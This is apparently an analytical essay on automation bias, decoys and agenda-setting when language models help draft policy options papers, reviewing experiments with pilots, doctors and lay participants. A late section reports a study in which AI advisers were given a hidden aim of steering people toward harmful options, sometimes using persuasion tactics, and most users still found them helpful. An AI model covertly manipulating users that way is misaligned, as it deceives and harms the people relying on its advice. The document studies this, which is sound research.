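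Radiologists don't all err in the same direction when they weigh AI advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists gave AI advice on X-rays less weight than it deserved. In Dratsch's study, radiologists gave far too much weight to wrong suggestions.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In a typical experiment, on identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination tended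 to beat both. In an experiment on identifying birds, for example, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the combination 90%.

The results also depended on the type of task. When people chose among given answers, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better on average, but the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Only about a tenth of the results concerned creation, and the experiments mostly predate the wide use of language models. An options paper involves both kinds of task, because officials and the model create it and the minister decides from it. Taken at face value, these results favour using AI more for the drafting than for the choice. But a draft that reads well can still give the minister a wrong figure, and an experiment that scores only the draft wouldn't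 capture that.

These findings conflict less than their names suggest, because the experiments gave people different opportunities to see mistakes. Dietvorst's participants saw the model's errors before they chose, whereas Skitka's students could find an error only by looking at a gauge while doing something else. The experiments also involved different choices. A person decides once, deliberately, whether to use a machine, but may make the small decision whether to check its next output hundreds of times while busy. An official could easily say that he distrusts language models and refuse to let one recommend an option, yet still leave its £350 figure in the paper.

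Researchers could test this explanation with an experiment. They could give officials a tool with a fixed error rate, show half of them its past mistakes, and, separately, give half of them one-click access to the source of each figure. If the explanation is right, seeing past mistakes should make officials reject more advice of every kind, including good advice, so over-reliance would fall and under-reliance would rise. Easy access to sources should mainly make them reject wrong advice. If seeing past mistakes alone made officials better at telling good advice from wrong advice, that would count against the explanation.

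### Language models

A cockpit aid gives a short instruction, whereas a language model gives an answer with reasons, often at the user's request. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, that reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors. Parasuraman and Manzey described the same cycle with monitoring aids instead of chatbots.

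The finding seems to come from Spatola (2024), *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, which compared chatbots that gave only instructions, only answers, or both. His 2026 article gives no effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its strength. It also reports that human experts still influence people's decisions more than algorithms do, so a senior official's confident memo may be just as hard to resist.

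Newer studies of AI that gives direct answers found similar effects. MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that MIT Media Lab researchers found an AI that simply supplies answers was more likely to foster reliance. People whose AI asked them guiding questions were later better at judging news without help, though the questions could slow them down at first. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine can measurably erode problem solving skills* describes an experiment with 15 fraction problems. People with an AI assistant solved nearly all of the first 12, but when the researchers removed it for the last three, they got fewer right than a control group and skipped almost twice as many. A second experiment, designed to fix a flaw in the first, showed the same pattern. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so some of the skipping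 may reflect the low stakes. Solving fractions unaided is also a different skill from spotting a wrong figure in a finished paper.

Kovach and colleagues looked more closely at how advice changes a belief, using an image classifier as the adviser. They showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21, then showed them the AI's verdict and asked again, collecting 60,252 pairs of estimates. On average, people moved their estimates seven percentage points towards the AI's verdict. Those who were already nearly sure hardly moved when the AI agreed with them, but moved more than anyone else when it disagreed.

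Suppose the AI is three times as likely to say "over 21" about someone who is over 21 as about someone who isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a person who starts at 50% should then move to 75%, a change of 25 points, while a person who starts at 10% should move only to 25%, a change of 15. The participants instead made their larger changes from the extremes, whether or not the researchers told them how accurate the AI was. If ministers behave similarly, a paper that contradicts their firm opinion may sway them more than they expect. When a wrong figure agrees with what a minister already thought, her belief won't change, and comparing her views before and after reading will show no influence.

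A forecasting game about city management is closer to policy work. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 participants forecast figures for municipal tasks, saw advice and then revised their forecasts. When the advice came from two AI sources, they gave their own first judgement about a third of the weight. Weighting their judgement and the two AI sources equally would produce the same share, so the result doesn't necessarily mean they surrendered their judgement to the AI.

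The strongest test with trained professionals is a randomised trial in Pakistan from summer 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

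Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If it came entirely from the three cases with flawed recommendations, the gap on those cases would be about 28 points. The course evidently didn't fully protect the doctors from automation bias, and they were free not to use the tool.

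The trial, a preprint, can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. Its control group received correct recommendations, so part of the gap may come from help that the control group got and the other doctors didn't. Measuring how far the errors misled those doctors would require a third group working without AI. The trial also had errors in half of the recommendations, more than most people would tolerate in a tool they use every day. If the attention account is right, doctors who had used a more reliable model for months might check less and catch a smaller share of its errors.

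### From the cockpit to the minister's desk

Time pressure clearly carries over. A minister who gets a paper at half past four for a five o'clock decision has less opportunity to check it than the students did, and officials with a stack of drafts have other tasks to attend to. Past reliability may carry over too. If the last 20 AI-drafted papers caused no trouble, the official who clears them has become less inclined to check the next one. Some of those papers may have contained errors, but a wrong figure that nobody notices has the same effect on the official as a right one.

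Policy differs most from the cockpit in how slowly feedback arrives. Pilots usually learn within minutes that an engine wasn't on fire. If insulation saves £200 a year instead of £350, the first evidence will take at least one winter to arrive and will be mixed with the effects of weather and energy prices. By then the minister may have moved to another department. According to the attention account, people start checking again when they notice failures, so slow feedback should make the problem worse. It also makes algorithm aversion less likely, because people aren't put off by mistakes they don't see.

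Checking is also more work for the official than for the students, who only had to glance at a gauge they knew to be accurate. He has to find the trial, read it and judge whether its homes resemble those in the scheme, and the trial itself may be wrong. His one advantage over a pilot is that most policy papers can wait a day if someone insists.

Finally, the tasks in the experiments all had a right answer, so the results are a better guide to whether someone will catch the £350 error than to how well the minister will choose between the rebate and the insulation. This limit applies less to omission errors, because someone can show that boiler loans were feasible and missing from the list, even if nobody can prove that the minister should have chosen them.

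## Whether several options work better than one recommendation

The cockpit aid in Skitka's experiment gave one instruction at a time, which a student could only follow or ignore. An options paper gives the minister alternatives to compare. This should help if people over-rely on machines because a single answer stops them from looking further. Experiments with pilots, and with lay people judging house prices, incomes and news stories, suggest that alternatives do help when the machine is often wrong. People tend to do better with a single recommendation when the machine is usually right.

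### Thirty pilots and four storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a flight-planning program and four flights with bad weather in the way. Every pilot could look at the same weather maps, and the program worked out the fuel and arrival time for any route. Ten pilots used each of three designs:

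- Sketching: the pilot drew his own routes on the map, point by point.
- Constraints: he could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the program for the shortest route within them.
- Automatic: he had both of these tools, but the program also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

The third flight ran from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, some too tall to fly over. The program suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow and merge. The researchers had picked this case because the suggested route was poor. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so it made no allowance for a storm that grew or drifted. Four of the ten pilots who got the automatic suggestion chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten who used constraints and one of the ten who sketched routes.

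Those four probably looked at other routes before accepting the suggestion, since nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those with constraints. Several pilots in the automatic group then made the same mistake. They produced a western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes on the last third of it, and rejected it for that reason alone. With no other route in mind, they went back to the suggestion without asking how far they could trust the forecast around the suggested route. One of them said in the debriefing that he preferred the western route.

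A person can compare alternatives and still end up with the AI's first answer by default. A minister could reject the insulation because it starts saving a year late and the grant because it reaches too few homes, then approve the rebate without looking for faults in it because it is the only option left.

Pilots who drew their own routes made mistakes too. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route built it one leg at a time, picking the next point that looked clear of the nearest storm, and never compared the whole route with the western one. Another went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. On the second flight the best way round was north, but four of the ten sketching pilots went south, where headwinds added about 3% to their fuel use and eight minutes to the flight. Three sketching pilots hadn't looked at the wind map.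 Everyone in the automatic group went north, as the program suggested. As with Skitka's students, whether the machine's advice helped or hurt people depended on how good it was.

These groups are very small. Smith, McCoy and colleagues report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still occur by chance in about three out of ten experiments of this size.

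The first flight gives firmer evidence, because the groups differed more and the pilots thought aloud. The program's route passed north of a storm and then turned south close to the storm's forecast edge. In each of the two groups that could get routes from the program, nine of ten pilots took this route. Only two of the ten sketching pilots did, and six stayed further north. To draw the next leg, a sketching pilot had to zoom in on the point where he could turn. There he saw how near the storm would be and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country and concluded that it was fine. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "over-reliance" too shallow an explanation, since the design determined which question the pilot asked himself.

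The same thing could easily happen with a policy paper. An official who builds the insulation option herself has to enter a savings figure and ask where it comes from. If a model hands her three finished options, she sees the equivalent of the national map. But in this case, both the program's route and the more cautious ones were reasonable, so the extra thought didn't clearly produce a better decision.

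*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes a repeat of the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) draws on both the dispatchers and the pilots. It concludes that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation can change how they assess the situation as well as how they judge the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision. The 57 people were split across three designs, so each design had only about 19 users.

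All three designs let a pilot compare up to four routes side by side, but the program suggested only one at a time. To remedy the problems they had found, Layton and colleagues proposed having the program suggest the best route of each kind, such as the best one north of the storm and the best one south of it, for the pilot to compare. In the heating case, that would mean suggesting the best rebate, the best grant and the best insulation scheme rather than three sizes of rebate. They expected the pilot to stay involved because he would have to look at the weather to choose. But they also warned that users might fixate on the suggested routes and miss a better one that the program hadn't found, or fail to notice that one of the suggestions was poor.

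The fourth flight most resembles a policy choice. Going north of an isolated storm saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, while going south kept the aircraft clear of a storm that was drifting north-east. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three stayed on the original route. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right. Seven of the ten pilots in the automatic group took the northern route, which the program had suggested, compared with five in each of the other two groups. That difference could easily be due to chance. But if the suggestion did sway two pilots, it changed how they weighed fuel against safety, which a count of errors would not detect.

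### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a format called evaluative AI. The machine may narrow the options, but it doesn't have to recommend one. The person picks a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it. They can then do the same for another, or ask how any two compare.

In his example, a doctor has an image of a skin lesion and seven possible diagnoses. The program highlights three that seem likely. If the doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the program lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor weighs the evidence and decides whether to look at another diagnosis.

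Miller distinguishes this from contrastive explanation, in which a machine makes a recommendation and explains why it is better than some alternative. He regards such explanations as persuasion, because they always defend the recommended answer. An options paper that marks the rebate as preferred can have the same fault. It may explain why the rebate is better than the grant or the insulation without comparing those two with each other, which is the comparison the minister needs if she dislikes the rebate.

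An ordinary options paper falls between a recommendation and Miller's proposal. It gives evidence on several courses of action, as he wants, but the drafter has already chosen which ones to include. Under evaluative AI, the minister could ask about boiler loans even if nobody had listed them, though she would have to think of them herself.

Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people to choose between two imagined friends, one who always gives an opinion and defends it, and one who only comments on your ideas. All but three preferred the second. But people may like that kind of help without making better decisions, and Miller's own sources suggest that an open mind isn't enough. He describes a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every diagnosis did not do much better. The trainees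 who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If policy works the same way, a minister who leans towards insulation might learn more from asking for the strongest case against it than from reading a balanced comparison of three options.

Miller intends the format for infrequent, medium- or high-stakes decisions where the person is accountable and has time to explore the options. The heating decision fits that description unless the options paper arrives at half past four, too late for the person to explore them. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI doesn't help establish how much each outcome matters to the people it affects, which is a large part of choosing between a rebate and a grant. He also acknowledges that people who have ignored machines' explanations may ignore their evidence too.

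### What happened when researchers tested the idea

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared the approach with an ordinary recommendation. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 American houses would sell for a low, medium or high price, given six facts such as its age, location and construction quality. A statistical model had already predicted the price category of each house, and the researchers chose six houses it got right and six it got wrong. One group saw the prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction.

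| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed with the model when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prediction and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% |
| The evidence for a hidden prediction | 58.8% | 54.2% |
| The evidence on all three prices | 75.6% | 53.3% |

The right-hand column shows over-reliance, and under-reliance is 100% minus the middle column. Showing evidence on every option cut over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and raised under-reliance by about seven. Two of the groups never saw a prediction, so their figures measure only agreement with the model, and some of that agreement would have happened anyway.

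The gap between the two columns shows how well people told good predictions from bad ones. People who saw the prediction agreed with it only eight points less often when it was wrong than when it was right. With evidence on all three prices, the gap was 22 points. Hiding the prediction without adding evidence on the other prices produced a gap of less than five points, so those participants mostly agreed with the model less often, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that the evidence on the alternatives helped, and that hiding the recommendation did little by itself.

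All three groups took about 18 minutes, so the format added no time. Participants also stated how likely they thought each price was. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate a Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so a lower score is better. The group with evidence on every price scored 0.27, a small but real improvement over the other groups' 0.29 and 0.30.

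A second experiment, in which 95 people explained their answers, showed how the format can fail. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw that evidence chose medium, but the house belonged in the high bracket. Laying out the options didn't help them because the evidence was misleading. A false £350 in a minister's paper would mislead her in the same way.

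### How often the machine is right

The model in the house-price experiment was wrong half the time, and a ministry would be unlikely to keep such a tool, but the results allow a rough estimate for a more accurate one. When people saw evidence on all the options instead of a recommendation, they gave 6.6 fewer right answers per 100 cases in which the model was right, and agreed with 20.6 fewer wrong predictions per 100 cases in which it was wrong. If everyone who avoided a wrong prediction then found the right answer, which is a generous assumption, and people behaved the same way however accurate the model was, the two formats would produce the same number of right answers with a model that is right about 76% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, showing evidence on all the options would lose about six right answers per 100 cases and gain at most about two.

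Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, found a reversal of this kind. They asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Everyone answered first, then got help from an AI system and could change their answer. The AI had one of three roles:

- As a recommender, it named the category it thought most likely and highlighted the words that counted for and against that category.
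- As an analyser, it highlighted words for and against every category and marked two as plausible, without choosing between them.
- As a devil's advocate, it presented only evidence against the participant's answer, even if its own prediction was the same, and pointed out one alternative.

Some participants worked with an AI that was right on 90% of the items, and others worked with one that was right on 65%. The researchers told participants which one they had. In pilot tests, people working alone were right on about 80%.

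When the more accurate AI acted as a recommender, participants got more answers right than when it acted as an analyser or devil's advocate. The recommender's advantage was that people rejected fewer right answers. With the less accurate AI, participants tended to do best with the analyser, though its lead was statistically significant only over the devil's advocate. They over-relied on this AI more when it acted as a recommender than in either other role.

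There are three reasons to be cautious about the over-reliance figures. The more accurate AI was wrong on only two of the 20 items, so each participant's over-reliance on it was measured on just two news stories. Ma and colleagues also counted every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, even when that answer differed from the AI's prediction. And with 140 people in six groups, each group had little more than 20 members. Still, the direction of the result fits the house-price results, and it is plausible because a person who is right 80% of the time loses a lot by ignoring an AI that is right 90% of the time, but may gain from doubting one that is right 65% of the time.

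The devil's advocate did worse than its reputation might suggest. It led people to reject more of the weaker AI's correct predictions, because a critic who objects to every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong. Officials sometimes ask a language model to attack a proposal, and it will find objections even to a good one.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about each. Some participants worked alone, while others saw a model's estimate, its evidence for and against, or both. The evaluative group could open the evidence for and the evidence against with separate buttons.

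| Group | Brier score (lower is better) | Average time per estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evaluative (evidence on request) | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The differences in score were not statistically significant, so the evaluative group may have come last by chance. But the result does not support the idea that providing evidence on request improves decisions.

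Kornowicz's results may differ from those of Le and colleagues for several reasons. His model put 15 of 20 people on the correct side of the median, an accuracy of 75%. By the rough calculation above, the two formats should perform equally well at almost exactly that accuracy. His participants also had to click to see the evidence, and only 63% of the evaluative group did so every time, whereas the house-price experiment showed the evidence by default. Each person in his study made only four estimates, so individual scores varied a lot, and he chose his sample size to detect medium-sized effects. He could therefore have missed an improvement as small as the one for house prices.

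I find the number of possible answers just as important, though neither experiment isolated it.

When there are only two possible answers, evidence that someone earns more than the median is also evidence against the other answer. Listing the evidence in two columns therefore amounts to giving a recommendation, except that the reader has to add it up herself. With three possible prices, a person could see that low and medium had equally strong support, and some of Le's participants wrote that this was why they were unsure.

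Kornowicz also asked people how they had reached their estimates. Those without AI mentioned about three of the 20 facts on average, and those in the evaluative group mentioned 1.6. The evaluative group may have written about the AI's evidence instead, but he suspects they let the AI do some of their thinking, even though it recommended nothing. A minister who reads a balanced paper may likewise stop thinking about whatever it doesn't mention.

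### Who moves first

The pilots in the automatic group saw a route before they had studied the weather, and one compared it with the original route before he opened a weather map. Other research also suggests that this order matters. In the studies that Le and colleagues review, people who see the machine's answer first tend to decide faster and feel more confident, but they also anchor on that answer more often. People who commit to their own answer first follow fewer wrong recommendations.

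People who answer before seeing the AI's advice can become too attached to their own answer. Le and colleagues describe studies in which radiologists who read an X-ray first made less use of the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. Another study in their review found no significant difference in accuracy between answering before and after seeing the advice. Miller reports a similar trade-off for designs that delay the machine's answer or make people commit to their own first. These designs reduced over-reliance slightly without a significant gain in performance, and participants liked them least.

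The format of AI help still matters when people answer first. All of Ma's participants answered before they saw any help, yet those with the weaker AI over-relied on it more when it made a recommendation than when it analysed every category. Order and format seem to have separate effects, although no experiment here varied both.

A minister normally reads the options in an AI-drafted paper before she has written down what she would do, and probably before she has decided how much she cares about speed compared with total savings. Leaving out a recommendation doesn't change that order. If Smith's conclusion about pilots and dispatchers holds for ministers, the first draft may also affect what she takes the problem to be. If the paper opens with this winter's bills, for example, she may compare ways of paying them, and insulation then looks slow.

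### From routes and prices to policies

None of these experiments used policy options. The pilots and dispatchers were the only professionals choosing a course of action, and their program calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route they tried. Nobody can test a heating scheme that way. The other participants were lay people classifying houses, incomes and news stories, and every item had an answer the researchers could check.

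The results still suggest that a list works better than a recommendation only if its alternatives are ones a sensible person might choose. The analyser that helped people with the weaker AI marked two plausible categories, and Kornowicz cites an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which people classified images more accurately when they saw a set of likely answers. If a model lists the insulation beside a £5 rebate and a proposal to do nothing, the minister is in effect getting a single recommendation.

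The evidence on marking an option as preferred is thinner. Marking one moves a paper up a level on Sheridan's scale, and the pilots' habit of falling back on the first suggestion is a reason to avoid it. But Le and colleagues didn't test marking one option while presenting evidence on all of them. Kornowicz came closest, and his participants scored 0.201 with a recommendation and evidence and 0.185 with evidence alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A ministry that only removes the word "recommended" shouldn't expect much effect, especially if the preferred option still comes first and has the longest list of advantages.

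A list also doesn't protect its reader equally well against every kind of error. A minister who compares the options can correct a bad ranking if the model has described them accurately, but if the model gets a figure wrong, every comparison that uses it will be wrong too. The people who misjudged the high-priced house had evidence on all three prices and read it correctly. The pilots who sketched on the first flight were better at questioning the forecast because drawing the route had made them engage with it directly. A minister reading three finished columns has no similar reason to question the £350.

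The case for offering several options is strongest when the choice is between values. In the experiments, the main drawback of offering options was that people rejected right answers, so a single recommendation worked better when the machine was accurate. But when the rebate and the grant are both defensible and the figures are sound, there is no right answer to reject, so that drawback disappears and the 76% break-even point doesn't apply.

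## Who decides which options are on the list

The minister can choose between the rebate and the grant only if the paper includes both. So whoever drafts the paper has some power over the result without recommending anything. The argument that this power matters goes like this:

1. A decision-maker usually chooses from the list in front of her.
2. The drafter decides what is on the list.
3. So the drafter limits the outcome, even when the decision-maker chooses freely.

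The conclusion follows if both premises hold, but each is only partly true.

Ministers don't always choose from the list. They take office with promises to keep, and they can send a paper back. In Gilbert's story about pizza and beer, four men made policy overnight without a list. The first premise fits best when the minister knows little about the subject or has little time. Even people who can add options may accept the machine's suggestion, as four of the ten pilots in Layton's automatic group did on the flight to San Antonio.

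Drafters don't fully control the list either. The minister's request, the budget and the law rule out many options before they start writing, and other departments may add some. When a language model writes the first version, the official who wrote the prompt, the company that trained the model and whoever edits the result all shape the draft, and any of them can cause an option to be left out. Ji locates some of this power at an earlier stage, when a system defines the problem, for example by turning a person's need into a predicted cost. If the draft treats cold homes as a problem of high bills, a rebate is a more obvious option than a new boiler.

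How tightly the list limits the minister depends on what it leaves out, and on what happens if she refuses everything on it.

### Take it or leave it

Political scientists have studied the effect of refusal since 1978, when Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* modelled local referendums on public spending. Officials propose a budget, and voters can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law, which may be zero. The model assumes that the officials want to spend as much as possible. They may want this for sincere reasons, as when a school superintendent believes that the schools need the money.

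A single minister can stand in for the voters. Suppose the heating budget is no longer fixed at £400m, and spending will be zero if she approves nothing. She wants to spend £400m, the drafter wants £900m, and she judges any amount by its distance from £400m. Since zero is £400m away from her ideal, she will accept anything up to £800m, which is equally far. She would refuse £900m, so the drafter offers £800m. (At exactly £800m she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters say yes.) She approves twice what she wanted, although nobody has misled her and she has made no mistake.

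A longer list may not help the decision-maker. If she wants to spend 4 and the drafter offers 8, 9 and 10, she will choose 8. A list of only 4 and 8 would let her spend exactly what she wants.

The result changes if she loses less by refusing, either because the status quo is better or because she can ask for another option. Suppose her staff can draft one at her ideal of 4, but only after a delay. The table gives her loss from refusing in the same units as her distance from 4.

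| Situation | Cost of refusing the offer | Highest offer she accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status quo is 0, no other option | 4 | 8 |
| Status quo is 2, no other option | 2 | 6 |
| Status quo is 0, new option after a long delay | 3 | 7 |
| Status quo is 0, new option after a short delay | 1 | 5 |
| Status quo is 0, new option at once | 0 | 4 |

The last three rows extend the original model, in which nobody can ask for more options. Romer and Rosenthal saw these "barriers to entry" in drawing up alternatives as the crucial feature of the process, and they left open how much power the drafter would keep if he had competitors. The extension assumes that the minister knows what to ask for. If she has never heard of boiler loans, she can only ask what else there is and hope that someone mentions them. If she gets the paper at half past four for a five o'clock decision, she has little time to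 ask for anything, so the first row applies.

The numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't predict what ministers will do. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, conceded that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Using it requires specifying what each side wants and knows, what the rules are and how far ahead people look. If the drafter misjudges the minister and offers 9, she refuses and he gets 0. An official who has worked with her for years might judge well what she will accept. A language model may have no preferred level of spending, though the official who prompts it may have one.

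But a list can limit her without any strategy behind it. If the model lists only 7 and 8 because most of its sources describe large programmes, she will spend 7. If it lists only 9 and 10, she will refuse both and nobody will get any help.

The same thing can happen with the original heating paper and its fixed budget. A minister who most wants to help the poorest households this winter would pick option B, the grant. If the draft leaves B out, she will pick the rebate, because insulation saves nothing until next year. Even if all 800,000 of the poorest households are among the 2 million that get the rebate, they will receive £160m between them instead of £400m. A minister who wants the largest total saving would pick insulation either way. Neither minister can tell from the paper that B is missing.

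### Decoys and middle options

A drafter can also influence the choice by adding a decoy, an option that hardly anyone will pick but that makes another option, called the target, look better. A decoy is clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the other options. For the heating paper, a decoy might be a £200 rebate that reaches only 1.8 million households but still costs £400m, because staff have to process applications. It is clearly worse than option A but reaches more homes than B, so it makes A look better but not B.

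The compromise effect is the tendency to favour an option because it lies between two others. Suppose the paper starts with only A and B. Adding an option that pays £1,000 to each of the 400,000 poorest households puts B in the middle, while adding one that pays £100 to each of 4 million households puts A there. Each would cost £400m, and a drafter could honestly include either.

*Decoy alternatives in policy choices* (1997) examined both effects in choices between policies. The effects contradict standard economic models, which assume that adding an irrelevant option doesn't change how people rank the rest. In consumer research, decoys usually work when people compare options described by numbers, and usually fail when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. Options papers consist largely of numbers, so decoys may work in them too.

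People who work in government are susceptible to decoys too. Belardinelli's doctoral thesis describes ten randomised trials with 600 Italian public workers, carried out with Nicola Bellé and Paola Cantarelli. The trials tested for several biases, and the workers were susceptible to decoys, among others. *The management of bias and noise in public sector decision-making* (2024) found that decoys also influenced public healthcare experts deciding on clinical cases.

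The best experiments on elected politicians tested related biases instead of decoys. Several hundred incumbents in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone to these biases as people outside politics. The politicians were more likely than the others to stick with whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo, and to continue a project because of money already spent. They are probably not immune to decoys either, but these experiments don't establish that.

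The minister's attachment to the status quo can either reduce or increase the drafter's power. In the worked example, if leaving the status quo feels as bad to her as missing her ideal by 1, she will accept only 7 instead of 8. But the drafter may gain power if he can choose which option the paper describes as the status quo, for instance by presenting the rebate as a continuation of last year's policy.

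A minister might choose the middle option to avoid the worst outcome, which isn't necessarily a bias. Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023), in *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, asked German legislators to resolve conflicts between other people's preferences. The legislators gave much more weight to what people liked least than to what they liked most. According to the University of Mannheim's *How politicians really decide*, preventing the worst outcome often mattered more to them than maximising the expected benefit. But the list still determines which outcome is worst. If it has only A and B, the £200 rebate is the worst option for the poorest households, and adding £100 for 4 million homes would change that.

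A language model might be expected to warn people about such effects. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested this with British and American adults, 3,793 of them in the final sample. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compared four groups:

- One group had no AI.
- One could click to ask a language model for advice.
- One had to send the model at least one message before answering.
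- One also had to consult the model, but it asked them questions to make them reflect instead of giving them answers.

In the decoy test, participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online subscription for $125. Half also saw a print-only subscription for $125, a decoy for the combined one. Among people without AI, the decoy didn't make the combined subscription more popular, contrary to earlier studies. The decoy had a larger effect on people who had to get the model's advice, cutting the share who chose the cheap subscription by about 30 percentage points, compared with about 10 in the group without AI.

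BIT's trials of the chatbot suggest a reason. The model could correctly explain that the decoy pushed people towards the combined subscription, and then recommend that subscription as the most logical choice. When there was no decoy, it could wrongly describe the expensive option as a trick and steer people to the cheap one. A warning about a bias therefore doesn't ensure that the advice after it is free of that bias.

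The model did much better on anchoring, the pull of a number that people have just seen. BIT showed people either 100 or 50,000, told them the number was random, and then asked how many babies are born in the United States each day. The correct answer is about 9,900. Without AI, the higher number raised the median answer by about 24,000, but among people who had to get the model's advice, it raised it by only about 2,000. In the group whose model asked questions instead of giving answers, the increase was still about 20,000, which is not clearly different from the increase without AI. A model that gave answers could supply roughly the right number of births, but the right subscription depends on the person and can't be looked up. If this explains the difference, a model could help a minister with a well-documented fact but might do little about a list that makes the rebate look better than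 it is.

Both results are uncertain because more people dropped out of one group than the other. In the group without AI, 94% of participants finished, compared with 70% of those who had to get the model's advice, and the people who left differed from those who stayed. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, this drop-out could have produced some of the effects or hidden effects in the opposite direction.

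### An adviser with a hidden aim

An adviser can also steer people without adding or removing options. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people worked through imaginary decisions about either money or personal conflicts. Each decision came with four options, of which the researchers considered one best and three harmful. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser and rated them again. One group had a neutral adviser, a second had one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had one with the same hidden aim that also used established persuasion tactics.

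| Adviser | Moved to a harmful option (money) | Moved to a harmful option (personal) | Moved to the best option (money) | Moved to the best option (personal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim raised harmful moves by about 33 percentage points in decisions about money and 30 in personal ones. On Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two percentages, both effects are 0.68, which by convention is between medium and large. (The abstract gives slightly different percentages for money, 62.3% against 35.8%, but the effect size matches the ones in the table.)

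The persuasion tactics barely increased harmful moves, but they seem to have made the adviser's hidden aim easier to spot. In the money scenarios, 13% of people with the plain hidden-aim adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose adviser also used tactics. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, so more people may have been suspicious. Still, 87% of those with the plain hidden-aim adviser called it helpful.

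The researchers set the adviser's aim, so the experiment measures how people respond to slanted advice, not how often commercial models give it. A chatbot can also answer a person's objections one by one, which a written paper can't, and several officials normally read a paper before the minister does. So the effect on a minister could well be smaller. But the experiment shows that a complete list isn't enough to protect her. An expert on fuel poverty would notice if the heating paper left out the grant, but might not notice if the paper included it and described it a little less warmly than the rebate.

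### What the model notices

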